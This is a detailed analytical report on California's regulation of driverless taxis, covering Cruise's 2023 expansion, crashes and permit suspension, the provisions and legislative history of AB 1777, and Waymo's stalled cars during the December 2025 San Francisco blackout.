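In February, Cruise had argued that the city was trying to reopen questions the CPUC had already decided. It said that the DMV was responsible for judging how well its cars drove, and that local officials could already cite them for non-moving violations, such as illegal parking. The city's lawyers replied that Cruise had omitted the important point that California law gave police no way to cite a driverless car for moving violations, such as driving over a fire hose or failing to yield to a siren.

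The CPUC approved both applications by three votes to one. In CPUC's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC’s Expanded Service* (2023), the commissioners agreed with much of what the city had told them. They called the fire scene incidents hazardous for first responders and for anyone near the emergency, and found that some of the cars' conduct broke the Vehicle Code. They approved the expansion anyway, for three reasons:

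- Their 2020 decision required a complete and reasonable plan for passenger safety, and Cruise had filed one. The decision set no minimum standard for how the cars performed.
- The DMV had authority over whether the cars could drive safely. Since it had approved Cruise for the whole city at all hours, the CPUC would not narrow that approval or limit the number of cars.
- The city's reports were "anecdotes" and not robust enough to change the outcome.

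The last reason is harsh on the city, because the CPUC had never required the companies to supply the data that would have replaced the anecdotes. It had only begun work on new reporting rules in May. Commissioner John Reynolds, who supported the technology, conceded in the press release, CPUC (2023), that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers.

The second reason partly reflected a choice by the commissioners. The city argued that the CPUC could allow Cruise to do less than the DMV had approved. The commissioners wrote in the same resolution that they could modify, suspend or revoke the permits they issued.

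The vote mainly affected fares. Both companies could already give free driverless rides throughout the city at any hour, and Cruise could charge at night in a limited area. The vote let both charge citywide at all hours, which gave them a reason to run many more cars. On August 16, San Francisco asked the CPUC to put Cruise's approval on hold.

### A fire truck and half a fleet

The next night, August 17, a Cruise car carrying one passenger collided with a fire truck at a downtown intersection. An ambulance took the passenger to the hospital with injuries that Cruise believed were not severe. Cruise said its car had entered the intersection on a green light. Police told Fox Business that the truck had its lights and sirens on (*Cruise robotaxi crashes into firetruck in San Francisco*). Both accounts can be true, but the green light is a weak defense because the duty to yield under section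 21806 still applies. Earlier that month, Nicholson had complained that it wasn't her firefighters' job to "babysit" the companies' vehicles (Hetzner, 2023, *GM’s Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis*).

Within two days, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its active fleet while it investigated what it called "recent concerning incidents". Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. The limit would last until the investigation ended and Cruise had taken corrective action. A Cruise spokesperson said the company improved road safety overall and looked forward to working with the department.

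Accounts differ on whether the cut was mandatory. Hull (2023), writing for Bloomberg, reported that state officials had "ordered" it. The DMV used the word "requested" in its own statement, which appears in Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*, and the California State Assembly calls the cut voluntary. The difference matters legally because the 2018 rules gave the DMV no power to impose a fleet limit as a penalty. If Cruise had refused, the department would have had to choose between suspending the company and letting the matter go, as Cruise presumably understood.

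Cruise limited its fleet at the DMV's request nine days after the CPUC had declined to impose a limit. This was the closest the state came to a penalty for obstruction. But a collision that injured a passenger prompted the request, and the DMV did not say how much weight it gave to the blocked streets and fire scenes.

### The October crash and the missing footage

On October 2, 2023, at about 9:30 p.m., a human driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk near 5th and Market streets. The pedestrian fell into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard but ran over the person before it stopped. The car then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, moving about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour before its final stop.

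A robotaxi should usually pull out of the traffic lane after something goes wrong, which dozens of stalled Cruise cars had failed to do. In this case, the software moved the car out of the lane without detecting the person underneath it.

According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), DMV staff and the CHP met Cruise's representatives on October 3 and were shown video from the car's cameras that ended at the first stop. The DMV said that Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again, and that the department found out from another government agency. The DMV asked for the full footage and received it on October 13. Cruise told the press that it had shared the material promptly and on its own initiative.

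On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, two of the permits it held, effective immediately. It suspended the deployment permit because it found that the cars were not safe for public operation, since the attempt to pull over had put an injured person at further risk, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by omitting that attempt. It suspended the testing permit because it found that Cruise's conduct posed an unreasonable risk to the public and that safety required immediate action.

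None of these grounds concerned obstruction. The only facts in the deployment order are about the crash and the video. It doesn't mention the fire hoses, the 911 calls or the fire truck collision in August. The state suspended the permits three weeks after the crash, whereas more than a year of complaints from the fire department had led at most to an agreed cut in the fleet.

California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says the department "suspended" the permits. Some later accounts say it "revoked" them, and the California State Assembly uses both words. The DMV set no end date for the suspension but told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement. Whether the permits were suspended or revoked made little practical difference, because Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a driver, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

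Under the CPUC's 2020 decision, the DMV's suspension automatically ended Cruise's authorization to carry passengers in the deployment program. Police could impound any car that Cruise operated under the suspended deployment permit, but the company could still test with a safety driver. Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* that within days the company had grounded its driverless cars across the country.

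### Little between a request and a shutdown

According to the city, a human driver who failed to yield to a fire engine in San Francisco faced a $490 fine and a point on their license. Police could ticket a robotaxi only for stopping illegally, such as in front of a fire station, and a parking ticket is a trivial cost for a company of Cruise's size.

The DMV could take away a company's permit or ask it to cooperate voluntarily. To suspend a company for blocking streets, the DMV would have had to rely on records the CPUC had just dismissed as anecdotes. A request worked in August because a Cruise car had just collided with a fire truck and the company had much to lose. A request would have been less effective with a company that had a better crash record.

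In the spring of 2023, the city was logging 30 or more complaints a month about Waymo's cars, including one about the blocked fire truck in Glen Park, but the DMV took no action against the company. The Cruise suspension removed the company that had caused most of the trouble but gave Waymo no new duties at fire scenes.

The CPUC had more freedom to act than the DMV because it could have attached conditions to its permits, but it had not set a standard for obstruction. On the day of the suspension, City Attorney David Chiu again called on the CPUC to reverse the expansion.

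Legislators took up the fire department's complaints in AB 1777 the following year. The DMV had asked Cruise to cut its fleet, but it did not have the power to order such a cut until its April 2026 regulations.

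## AB 1777 of 2024: a hotline, area-clearing orders and notices without fines

Assemblymember Phil Ting of San Francisco introduced Assembly Bill 1777 (AB 1777) on January 3, 2024, ten weeks after the DMV suspended Cruise. He wanted to let police ticket driverless cars and help fire crews contact someone who could move them. The bill Governor Newsom signed on September 27 no longer included the tickets but kept most of the help for fire crews.

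The final text of AB 1777 puts the duties toward emergency officials in section 38751 of the Vehicle Code and the notice of noncompliance in section 38752. Some committee papers cite section 38750(i) for these duties, but that subdivision is about zero-emission cars. Section 38751 took effect on July 1, 2026, and stays in this form until July 1, 2028, when SB 1246 replaces it with a longer version.

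### A person on the line within 30 seconds

Darius Luttropp of the San Francisco Fire Department told a Senate committee in June 2024 that dispatchers had called robotaxi companies' lines for first responders and reached voicemail, and that sometimes nobody called back. He also said that because the department does not give firefighters cell phones, some had to lean in through a robotaxi's window to hear a remote adviser over the car's speaker. The department considers this unsafe. CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Transportation* (2024) has the transcript.

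AB 1777 requires each company to keep a dedicated emergency telephone line for dispatchers, free to public agencies, for as long as any of its cars is on a public road. A "remote human operator" must answer within 30 seconds. The company must also equip every car with a two-way voice device so that people standing next to the car can reach such an operator within 30 seconds of a request.

The operator who answers must have "situational awareness", which the statute does not define. It presumably means knowing where the cars are and what is happening around them. The company must also continuously monitor each car's status, so the operator should not have to ask which car is in trouble.

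That operator must be able to immobilize the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. This improves on the 2018 rules, under which the person who answered might only have been able to watch. But because the three abilities are joined by "or", a company could argue that any one of them is enough. That would be a poor reading, since immobilizing a car that is already blocking a fire engine would leave the engine blocked.

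The 30-second limit also applies only to answering the call. Section 38751 sets no deadline for getting the car out of the way. It requires the operator to be able to move the car but does not explicitly require the operator to do so when a firefighter asks.

### Getting into the car

Some first responders did not want to go through an operator. The staff of the Senate Transportation Committee reported this before the June hearing and suggested an amendment, and Ting accepted the committee's changes. If a car has an override system that lets someone at the scene move it, the company must give law enforcement and firefighters access to that system in an emergency. They can then stop the car completely or move it as far as the emergency requires.

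AB 1777 refers back to the controls that the 2012 statute required for the "operator" and opens them to fire crews and police.

The duty applies to cars "equipped with an override system", so companies do not have to install one. It also mentions only law enforcement and firefighters, so an ambulance crew from outside a fire department can use the telephone line and the voice device but has no stated right to the override.

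The company must train police and firefighters to use the override, review the training regularly and update it when needed. The statute does not set a number of hours, a common syllabus or a deadline for a department's crews to complete the training. San Francisco had complained in 2023 that each company ran its own training, and AB 1777 did not change that.

The bill lost a feature that firefighters had asked for, a signal on each car showing its status. Luttropp described slow communication and uncertainty in the street. Crews cannot tell whether a stopped robotaxi will stay put, so a firefighter may have to stand in front of it instead of working on the fire. The August 6 draft still required the signal, which had to be readable from at least 50 feet away. It would have shown that the self-driving technology was off and the car would stay still, that a remote operator was attending to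 it, or that it was following an official's direction. Ordinary hazard lights would not have counted.

The companies fought hardest against requiring a visible signal that a car would stay where it was. Renée Gibson of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association told the June hearing that vehicle design was a federal matter and that companies might not be able to redesign their cars in time. Committee staff noted that no such signal yet existed. The Senate removed the requirement on August 23. A crew can now ask the remote operator whether the car will stay where it is, but can't tell by looking at the car. The Assembly's last analysis of the bill describes this change as removing "a communication device", which is easy to mistake for the voice device that is still in the law.

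### Two minutes to direct the fleet

An emergency geofencing message is meant to keep robotaxis from reaching an emergency scene. A geofence is a boundary on a map that a vehicle's software treats as real. Under section 38751, an emergency response official may use any commonly available means of communication to send a company a message directing its cars to leave or avoid an area. The official identifies the area by street address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary means. The official must also say how long the order will initially last, and can extend it.

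The company then has two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet". This deadline applies only to sending the instruction. A car in heavy traffic may need longer to leave the area, and a stalled car may be unable to leave.

Luttropp's testimony considerably weakens opponents' objection that protocols for such messages did not exist. San Francisco was already sending the companies about 20 messages a day, covering roughly 5 percent of its calls. It sent them when it expected several crews to be working in traffic lanes, mostly at building fires, major crashes and incidents with many casualties. He said that cities in Arizona and Texas were using the system too. But the companies had no legal deadline to act on San Francisco's messages.

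A city that has never sent an area-clearing order first tells the company that it wants to start. The company then has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to supply the necessary information, so a city that waits until the day of a wildfire may have no working way to send the order.

The law also covers less than Ting suggested in June, when he told the senators that San Francisco could use a geofence to keep robotaxis away from its Pride parade. The April draft listed planned events and construction zones among the reasons for a message, but the final text allows a message only "because of an emergency", which has to be sudden and unexpected. Section 38751 therefore does not require a company to stay away from a planned parade, though the company may well agree to.

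The list of people who can give these orders also changed late. The August 6 draft named dispatchers, traffic control officers and first responders, but the final version replaced traffic control officers with peace officers. The list is not exhaustive, so a city employee directing traffic around a fire might still count, though a company could dispute that. SB 1246 explicitly names such employees from 2028.

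### Who is exempt, and what the certificate covers

Section 38751 applies only to manufacturers whose vehicles operate with no human operator inside. Earlier drafts covered more manufacturers. Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 1777 (Ting)* (2024), an analysis for an April 22 hearing, pointed out that Mercedes-Benz would have needed a hotline and a remote operator for cars that already had a driver behind the wheel.

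Commercial vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more are exempt from some of the duties, unless they carry passengers. When the Senate committee met in June, California did not yet allow heavy autonomous trucks on its roads, but several companies were developing them. Gatik, Aurora, Waabi, Kodiak and the California Trucking Association said at the hearing that they were dropping their opposition or would drop it once the amendments were in print.

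Before the DMV renews, reinstates or expands a permit, the company must certify that it is "in full compliance" with subdivision (b) of the section, which requires the telephone line, the voice device and the override. The certificate does not cover the geofencing duty, because that duty is in subdivision (d).

| Duty in section 38751 | Time limit | Applies to heavy trucks | In the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
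| Emergency telephone line | 30 seconds to answer | Yes | Yes |
| Voice device in the car | 30 seconds to reach an operator | No | Yes |
| Access to the override, with training | None | No | Yes |
| Directing cars away from an area | Two minutes to instruct the fleet | Yes | No |

The heavy trucks are exempt from the certificate as well, including for the telephone line.

A robotaxi company that ignored a geofencing message could therefore still sign its certificate truthfully. This looks like an oversight, because the two-minute deadline is the duty most likely to keep a fleet out of a fire crew's way. None of the committee analyses mentions it.

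Because deployment permits have no end date, a company that already carries passengers has to certify only when it wants to operate in more places or conditions, or to get a suspended permit back. The requirement therefore affects a company that keeps adding cities, but one that stays in its existing territory might never have to certify. The Assembly Committee on Transportation said the duties could be enforced only at those times, which was true of the bill alone. But the DMV could also write the duties into its own regulations and enforce them there, which it did in April 2026.

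The committee also warned that federal law potentially put all of the bill's safety provisions at risk, because a state may not set its own standard for any aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal standard already covers. The federal road safety agency had issued no standards specific to autonomous vehicles at that point. Ting told the Senate committee that he did not object to a national standard overriding his bill. The Legislature added section 38753, which keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part. The voice device seems more vulnerable to a federal challenge than the telephone line, because the device is equipment in the car and the line mainly requires staff.

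### The notice of noncompliance

Section 38752 gives police a way to document a traffic violation when a car has no driver to cite. A peace officer who observes an alleged violation of the Vehicle Code, or of a local traffic ordinance made under it, may issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance if the car's self-driving technology was engaged. The notice must include at least the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the license plate number.

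The notice goes to the manufacturer, which must send it to the DMV within 72 hours unless the DMV sets a different deadline. The California State Assembly noted in June 2026 that police do not have to send the DMV a copy, and that it was unclear how an officer could check whether the manufacturer had sent the notice.

A notice does not lead to a fine, because the statute does not set one or send the case to a court or official who could. Under the statute, a notice also creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can still dispute what happened. According to the Assembly's final analysis, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024), the bill did not say what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to forward one, or how a company can contest one. The Senate's analysis added that it was still unsettled whether the notices would be public.

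The DMV could not impose a fine of its own. The Assembly's analyst suggested that the department might ask the Legislature for the power to fine companies, and in the meantime adopt smaller restrictions on speed, hours, area or fleet size.

Firefighters generally cannot issue a notice because most of them are not peace officers. An officer who arrives after the event generally cannot issue one either, because the officer did not observe the violation. The notice applies whenever the technology was driving, even if someone was in the front seat.

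Section 38752 could not take effect until the DMV had issued regulations on the notices, and the Legislature set no deadline for them. The California State Assembly gives January 1, 2026 as the starting date, but that conflicts with the statute because the DMV did not finish the regulations until April 28. On a Los Angeles television station's website, Asperin (2026), in *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, incorrectly reported that the law let police issue "traffic citations" to manufacturers. Unlike a citation, a notice of noncompliance does not start a court case or lead to a fine.

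### A robotaxi at a fire

Suppose a building catches fire in San Francisco at 9:00 one evening after July 1, 2026, and an empty robotaxi is two blocks away. The city has sent the company geofencing messages for years. At 9:01 a dispatcher uses the same channel to send the address and order robotaxis to stay away for two hours. The company then has two minutes, until 9:03, to instruct its cars to avoid the area.

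At 9:02 the robotaxi turns into the street and stops with a wheel against a fire hose. The company has not missed its deadline, but the car has probably violated section 21707, which bars traffic from the block around a fire.

If a firefighter uses the voice device at 9:03, a person has to answer within 30 seconds. The dispatcher can call the telephone line at the same time, and the same limit applies there. The firefighter asks for the car to back up. If the operator can and does back it up, the street would be clear by about 9:05. That would be a large improvement on smashing the car's window, as a firefighter did in January 2023.

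If the operator cannot get the car to move, the firefighter can try the override, provided the car has one and the crew knows how to use it. Another firefighter may have to stand guard in front of the hood until someone confirms that the software is off.

If the override also fails, section 38751 does not require the company to send a technician or a tow truck, and it sets no deadline for removing the car. SB 1246 adds a requirement to send a technician, but not until 2028.

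After the fire, a police officer who saw the car drive into the block can write a notice for that, and a second if it ran over the hose. The company has 72 hours to forward the notices to the DMV, which decides what to do.

Now suppose that nobody had answered the voice device until 9:10. The company would have broken section 38751, but an officer probably could not issue a notice, because notices cover violations "by an autonomous vehicle" and a late answer is the company's failure. The late answer would matter the next time the company asked the DMV to renew or expand a permit, because it would have to certify full compliance. The statute does not specify whether one late answer, or ten, would make that certificate false. AB 1777 does not let the city sue or collect any money over anything that happened that evening.

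### How the fines came out of the bill

The January draft was a statement of intent a few lines long. A car that broke the law would get fines and points "in the same manner as a human driver", and the company would pay the fines.

In March Ting turned this into two enforcement powers. Police would cite the manufacturer for ordinary traffic infractions, and the DMV could impose "incremental enforcement measures", meaning limits on where, when, how fast and in what weather a company's cars could drive. These would have given the department an option between a request and a shutdown, which it had lacked with Cruise. An April amendment gave a company 60 days after a conviction to fix the flaw that had caused the violation.

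The Assembly Committee on Transportation liked the incremental measures and suggested adding limits on fleet size. It was less sure about the rest, because it was unclear how points would apply to a company with no driver's license, and the draft did not cover what would happen if a company missed the 60-day deadline. The committee approved the bill 15 to 0. The incremental measures had been removed by the time the Assembly passed the bill 72 to 0 on May 21, and the 60-day rule was gone by August.

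The citations lasted longer. At the Senate hearing in June, Senator Bob Archuleta asked whether a company would get three strikes, or four, before it had to take its cars off the road. Ting said there was no such system yet. He explained that all of a company's cars run on much the same software, so one flaw could produce three violations in a single day. This is a good argument against copying the points system, but it is weaker against fines because they can add up with each violation.

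Ting also told Archuleta that when one company's cars had looked dangerous, the DMV "acted immediately" and pulled its license. He must have meant Cruise, and "immediately" is generous, given how long the fire department had been complaining by then. Senate staff wrote in August that the DMV "has not been an active regulator in the AV space".

The citations were dropped because the courts objected. Jasperson (2024), in *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended August 23, 2024*, set out the position of the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts. In a letter of August 2, he called the plan "not operationally viable". He argued that traffic court is designed for individuals. When a driver ignores a ticket, the court adds fines and may suspend the license or collect from wages, tax refunds and bank accounts, but it was not clear that these methods would work on a manufacturer.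 He also warned that a company might not learn of its tickets in time, that the courts would accumulate unpaid fines, and that a malfunctioning car would stay on the road longer than if the DMV dealt with the problem directly.

Some of these arguments are persuasive, since a company has no wages to garnish and no driver's license to lose, and a court clerk cannot repair software. The concern about notice is weak for robotaxis because the DMV issues the companies' permits and knows where to find them, as Jasperson partly conceded. Companies also have bank accounts from which fines could be collected, and police could already ticket a robotaxi for parking illegally.

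The council objected to the court's involvement, not to the penalty. It wanted "an administrative process through the DMV", which could have included fines.

On August 23, the Senate rewrote the provision to take the cases out of traffic court, as the council had asked, but did not replace the tickets with another penalty. The governor's administration had requested the change, according to the Senate's analysis of August 29. Ting explained in the same document that the notice would correct violations sooner than a legal process and leave the DMV and the highway patrol free to adapt their rules as the technology changed. However, the final text sets no deadline for correcting violations.

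He told Mission Local more bluntly that tickets would become a cost of doing business for a company worth billions. "I am not doing this so I can fine the companies," he said. He wanted the DMV to get the data. He was probably right that a ticket of a few hundred dollars would not change how such a company behaves, but that is as much a reason to set a larger fine as to have no fine.

### Who changed sides

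The rewrite reduced opposition to the bill within a week. On August 28 the Judicial Council withdrew its opposition because the bill no longer concerned the courts. Tesla, the trucking association and several truck developers were on the Senate's list of opponents in mid-August but were no longer on it by August 29. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association was still listed.

Labor and consumer groups took their place. The California Professional Firefighters, a union body, opposed the bill, as did the state's labor federation and the Consumer Federation of California. The Consumer Attorneys of California had supported it two weeks earlier. The Teamsters, who represent commercial drivers, had said in June that the bill did not go far enough, and now said it went backward. They pointed out that a person who drives down the wrong side of the road can face a misdemeanor or felony charge, and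 that a recent video showed a Waymo doing the same thing in San Francisco. Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, told Mission Local that the companies would get "a courtesy note instead of an expensive ticket".

San Francisco, its fire department and its transport agency supported the bill to the end. The city had good reason to, because its fire crews had filed almost 100 written reports of interference in 2023 and the bill still included the telephone line, the voice device and the geofencing rule. Aaron Peskin, president of the city's Board of Supervisors and a persistent critic of the companies, thought it "kind of crazy" to treat machines better than people. He still called the bill a step in the right direction, because the state would collect information that the industry kept to itself.

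According to the Senate's analyst, opponents believed that unequal enforcement outweighed the gains for public safety. At fire scenes, the safety gains seem to outweigh unequal enforcement, because a ticket would have come after the event and, before AB 1777, no statute required anyone to answer a firefighter's call within a set time.

The Senate passed the bill on August 30 by 23 votes to 9. The Assembly, which had approved the earlier version with no votes against, agreed to the changes the next day by 41 to 1. Forty-one is the minimum needed to pass a bill in the 80-member Assembly.

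### AB 3061, the reporting bill

The Legislature showed with another 2024 bill that it was willing to let the DMV fine robotaxi companies for some things. Assemblymember Matt Haney, also of San Francisco, wrote Assembly Bill 3061 (AB 3061). From July 31, 2025, it would have required manufacturers to report to the DMV every collision, traffic violation and disengagement, and any assault or harassment of a passenger or safety driver. As the Assembly Committee on Transportation described the bill in April, the DMV could have fined companies that failed to report this data.

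AB 1777 and AB 3061 overlapped, and the committee asked their authors to reconcile them. At that point, AB 1777 would have required companies to report collisions within five days and to file quarterly figures on miles driven and on how often a car stopped by itself on a public road because it could no longer drive properly. The committee called the count of these stops "highly valuable", and AB 3061 did not require it. The existing reports could miss such stops because the companies held that a remote operator's takeover of an empty car was not a disengagement they had to report.

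The Senate took the reporting requirements out of AB 1777, and Newsom vetoed AB 3061, which would also have required reports. The DMV had published its own draft regulations on August 30, 2024, but did not finish them until April 2026. Until then, no California rule required a robotaxi company to tell the state when one of its cars blocked a fire engine.

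## The San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut electricity to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's robotaxis began stopping at intersections and staying there. Waymo was by then the only company selling driverless rides in the city. The Legislature had passed AB 1777 more than a year earlier, but the companies' duties toward emergency officials under the law would not take effect for another six months.

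### Why the cars stopped

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Sometimes the software also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits until someone answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company added this check out of caution in the early days of its service. The check had worked in smaller outages.

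Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the CPUC on January 30. Some traffic lights failed as early as noon, and the cars handled them for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above the usual number, the assistants fell behind, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and began parking its cars or calling them back to its depots. It told the public about the suspension a little after 7 p.m. (Mission Local, 2025) and resumed service the next day except where the power was still out.

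Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). One assistant for every 43 cars may be plenty when cars run into trouble at different times and in different cities. In a blackout, hundreds of cars run into the same problem within the same hour, and each one that waits in an intersection slows the traffic around it. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told city supervisors that the company can add assistants as demand rises, but it evidently could not add them fast enough on December 20.

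The company also pointed out that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The software could therefore usually handle a dark signal, but a car that had crossed several could still freeze at the next one and block the street.

### Where the figures come from

The most quoted figure, 1,593 stops, comes from Waymo's January filing. Each stop lasted at least two minutes, occurred in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and required outside help before the car could proceed. The CPUC had defined such "stoppage events" in a 2024 decision on data reporting. Waymo had 829 cars in the area at some point during those hours, so they averaged almost two stops each. KQED and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority both mistook the stops for cars and reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

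Waymo said that the total included cars held up by congestion or by another stationary vehicle, as well as those stopped at dark traffic lights, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car had needed help. The total also doesn't show how far beyond two minutes the stops lasted, which would matter more to an ambulance crew, and Waymo declined to give the supervisors that information.

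Between about 3 and 8 p.m., San Francisco dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The city believed that they spent a large majority of that time on hold but could not document it in detail. SFMTA filed the comments with the CPUC on February 13, also on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency management departments.

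One of these calls lasted 53 minutes. The city wrote in its filing that the staff member was on hold for "most of that time". Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the Department of Emergency Management, told the Board of Supervisors' land use committee at a March 2 hearing that the staff member was on hold for 53 minutes, and most later accounts follow her version.

The city also identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stalled Waymo cars blocked city transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The true number of incidents was probably higher, because city staff had more urgent work than writing reports. The 911 center took 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785, though the large majority were unrelated to robotaxis. Reports about the cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m.,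 after Waymo had suspended its service.

### How the cars were cleared

According to Waymo, more than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. The rest, 64 at most, ended when someone retrieved the car, though a few of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff and tow trucks had made 62 retrievals and that first responders had moved cars in two cases. The city had records of first responders moving a car in at least four incidents. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that tow truck operators said they had towed Waymos for hours before service resumed on Sunday.

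People had to drive or tow some of the cars away. The California State Assembly left these out when it later wrote that the cars "ultimately completed their trips and returned to their depot", which is true of most of them.

### Two fires and an ambulance

The fire department's dispatch records contain three cases in which Waymo cars got in its way.

The first incident was at the burning substation. The crew that arrived at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and firefighters had to move it so more units could get in. This happened more than two hours before the surge in requests that Waymo gave as the cause of the evening's trouble, so the surge does not explain this blockage.

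At 5:14 p.m. a dispatcher sent an ambulance to a location near Natoma and 7th streets, but a disabled Waymo blocked it on the way. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 to ask the company to move the car, and again at 5:55 to ask when its field team would arrive. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city did not report what happened to the patient.

At 5:32 p.m. firefighters were on their way to a building in Chinatown, near Grant Avenue. The first unit got there within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another unit. The city sent robotaxi companies messages at 5:32 and 5:37 telling them to keep their cars out of the area. At 5:43 a dispatcher called Waymo about a car that was fully blocking Grant Avenue, and was still on hold ten minutes later.

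Mayor Daniel Lurie, who was at the Department of Emergency Management, texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, at 5:46 p.m. that one of the company's cars was keeping a fire truck from a fire on Grant Avenue. Waymo suspended service nine minutes later, but it is not clear whether the text was the reason. Lurie did not learn that the streets were clear until 8:24 p.m., when Mawakana wrote that her staff should have told him earlier. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes the messages.

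Waymo's lawyer, Jack Stoddard, told the CPUC on January 9 that the company knew of a small number of stops in front of first responders' vehicles, all "of short duration". His account is hard to reconcile with an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late. In its written answer three weeks later, Waymo said it could not speculate about what first responders had experienced.

Campaigners made broader claims than the records support. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which later sponsored SB 1246, told the Assembly Committee on Transportation that robotaxis had blocked "fire trucks and ambulances". The fire department documented one delayed ambulance and interference at two fires. Joseph Augusto, an Uber and Lyft driver and SEIU member, told the CPUC that he had been stuck behind a frozen Waymo in heavy rain. His account is plausible, but he did not mention an emergency vehicle.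 Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance said the evening could be a "dress rehearsal" for an earthquake. Both men's groups represent drivers who compete with robotaxis for passengers, but the city gave the CPUC a similar warning about earthquakes.

### What Waymo changed

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests for remote help at dark traffic signals, so that it could react sooner. It could also notify its cars that a whole region was blacked out, which reduces the number of requests. Jain told the supervisors in March that cars in such a region no longer needed to contact a remote assistant at a dark signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

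Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response program, accepted "full responsibility for the communication gaps that occurred that evening". He said the company had not stopped service immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo had since improved its staffing for major incidents and given its hotline staff more training, but Cooper could not say how many people it had added. He also would not commit to the fire and emergency management departments' recommendation to connect the city's messages about emergency areas directly to Waymo's software.

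William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thought the cars could have avoided the traffic jams if Waymo had let them cross without a human check. He may well be right about traffic lights. After an earthquake, though, the cars might need help with rubble, fallen wires and closed bridges. Marking a region as blacked out would not solve those problems, so the number of people available to help would matter again.

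Waymo's hotline had failed before the blackout, although the company called the blackout a novel challenge. On June 8, 2025, while the city's emergency operations center was active, dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

### The state's inquiries

The blackout renewed calls for stricter regulation of robotaxis, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The CPUC already had an open proceeding on its rules for robotaxi passenger service, and its judge, Robert Mason, used it to question Waymo.

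On January 9, Mason asked how many cars had stopped, and Stoddard replied that the number was a trade secret. He argued that a competitor could combine it with a map of the dark traffic lights to work out how Waymo used its fleet. Mason asked whether the number alone was confidential, and Stoddard said yes (California Public Utilities Commission, *Prehearing Conference*, 2026).

Three days later, Mason ordered any company that wanted to keep its answers confidential to file a motion and a declaration of the facts behind each claim. Waymo published the number on the day of the deadline. It called the disclosure voluntary and continued to claim confidentiality for the stop data in its quarterly reports, so the city still could not see where the cars had stopped or for how long.

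The inquiry has led to little else at the CPUC. San Diego's transit agency cited the blackout when it protested Waymo's request to carry paying passengers in more of Northern and Southern California. In May 2026, CPUC staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions and found its answer "responsive". They approved the expansion on August 14 (California Public Utilities Commission, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026) and told the transit agency that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on the road.

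San Francisco had asked the CPUC to work with the DMV on requiring companies to write emergency plans suited to their fleet size, consult local agencies on the plans and test them in joint exercises. On September 4, Commissioner Matthew Baker issued a proposed decision in the proceeding, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026). It covers exemptions, permit reinstatement, airports and other administrative questions, but its listed issues do not include emergency plans.

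Waymo gave the DMV preliminary information about the blackout in confidence. By June 2026, the DMV had taken no action against the company. The DMV was already revising its regulations when the blackout happened, and it finished the revisions in April 2026.

### The law that night, and the law six months later

The 2018 rules still applied on December 20, and they set no time limit for answering first responders' calls. The city therefore could not say Waymo had missed a deadline, no matter how long a dispatcher stayed on hold.

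Section 38751, the part of AB 1777 that covers emergency officials, would have changed some of this if it had been in force:

| Duty from July 1, 2026 | What happened on December 20 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the emergency line within 30 seconds | Dispatchers waited on hold, one of them for most of 53 minutes | A clear violation |
| Instruct the fleet within two minutes of a geofencing message | The city sent two messages about the Chinatown fire, and a car still blocked a fire unit | A deadline for the instruction, but no help with a car that had already stalled |
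| Let firefighters and police use the car's override, if it has one | First responders moved several cars themselves | Little change |

The city could presumably have gone further and ordered Waymo's cars out of the whole blacked-out area, since a sudden power failure that large should count as an emergency. But a car waiting in an intersection for a remote assistant might have stayed there anyway.

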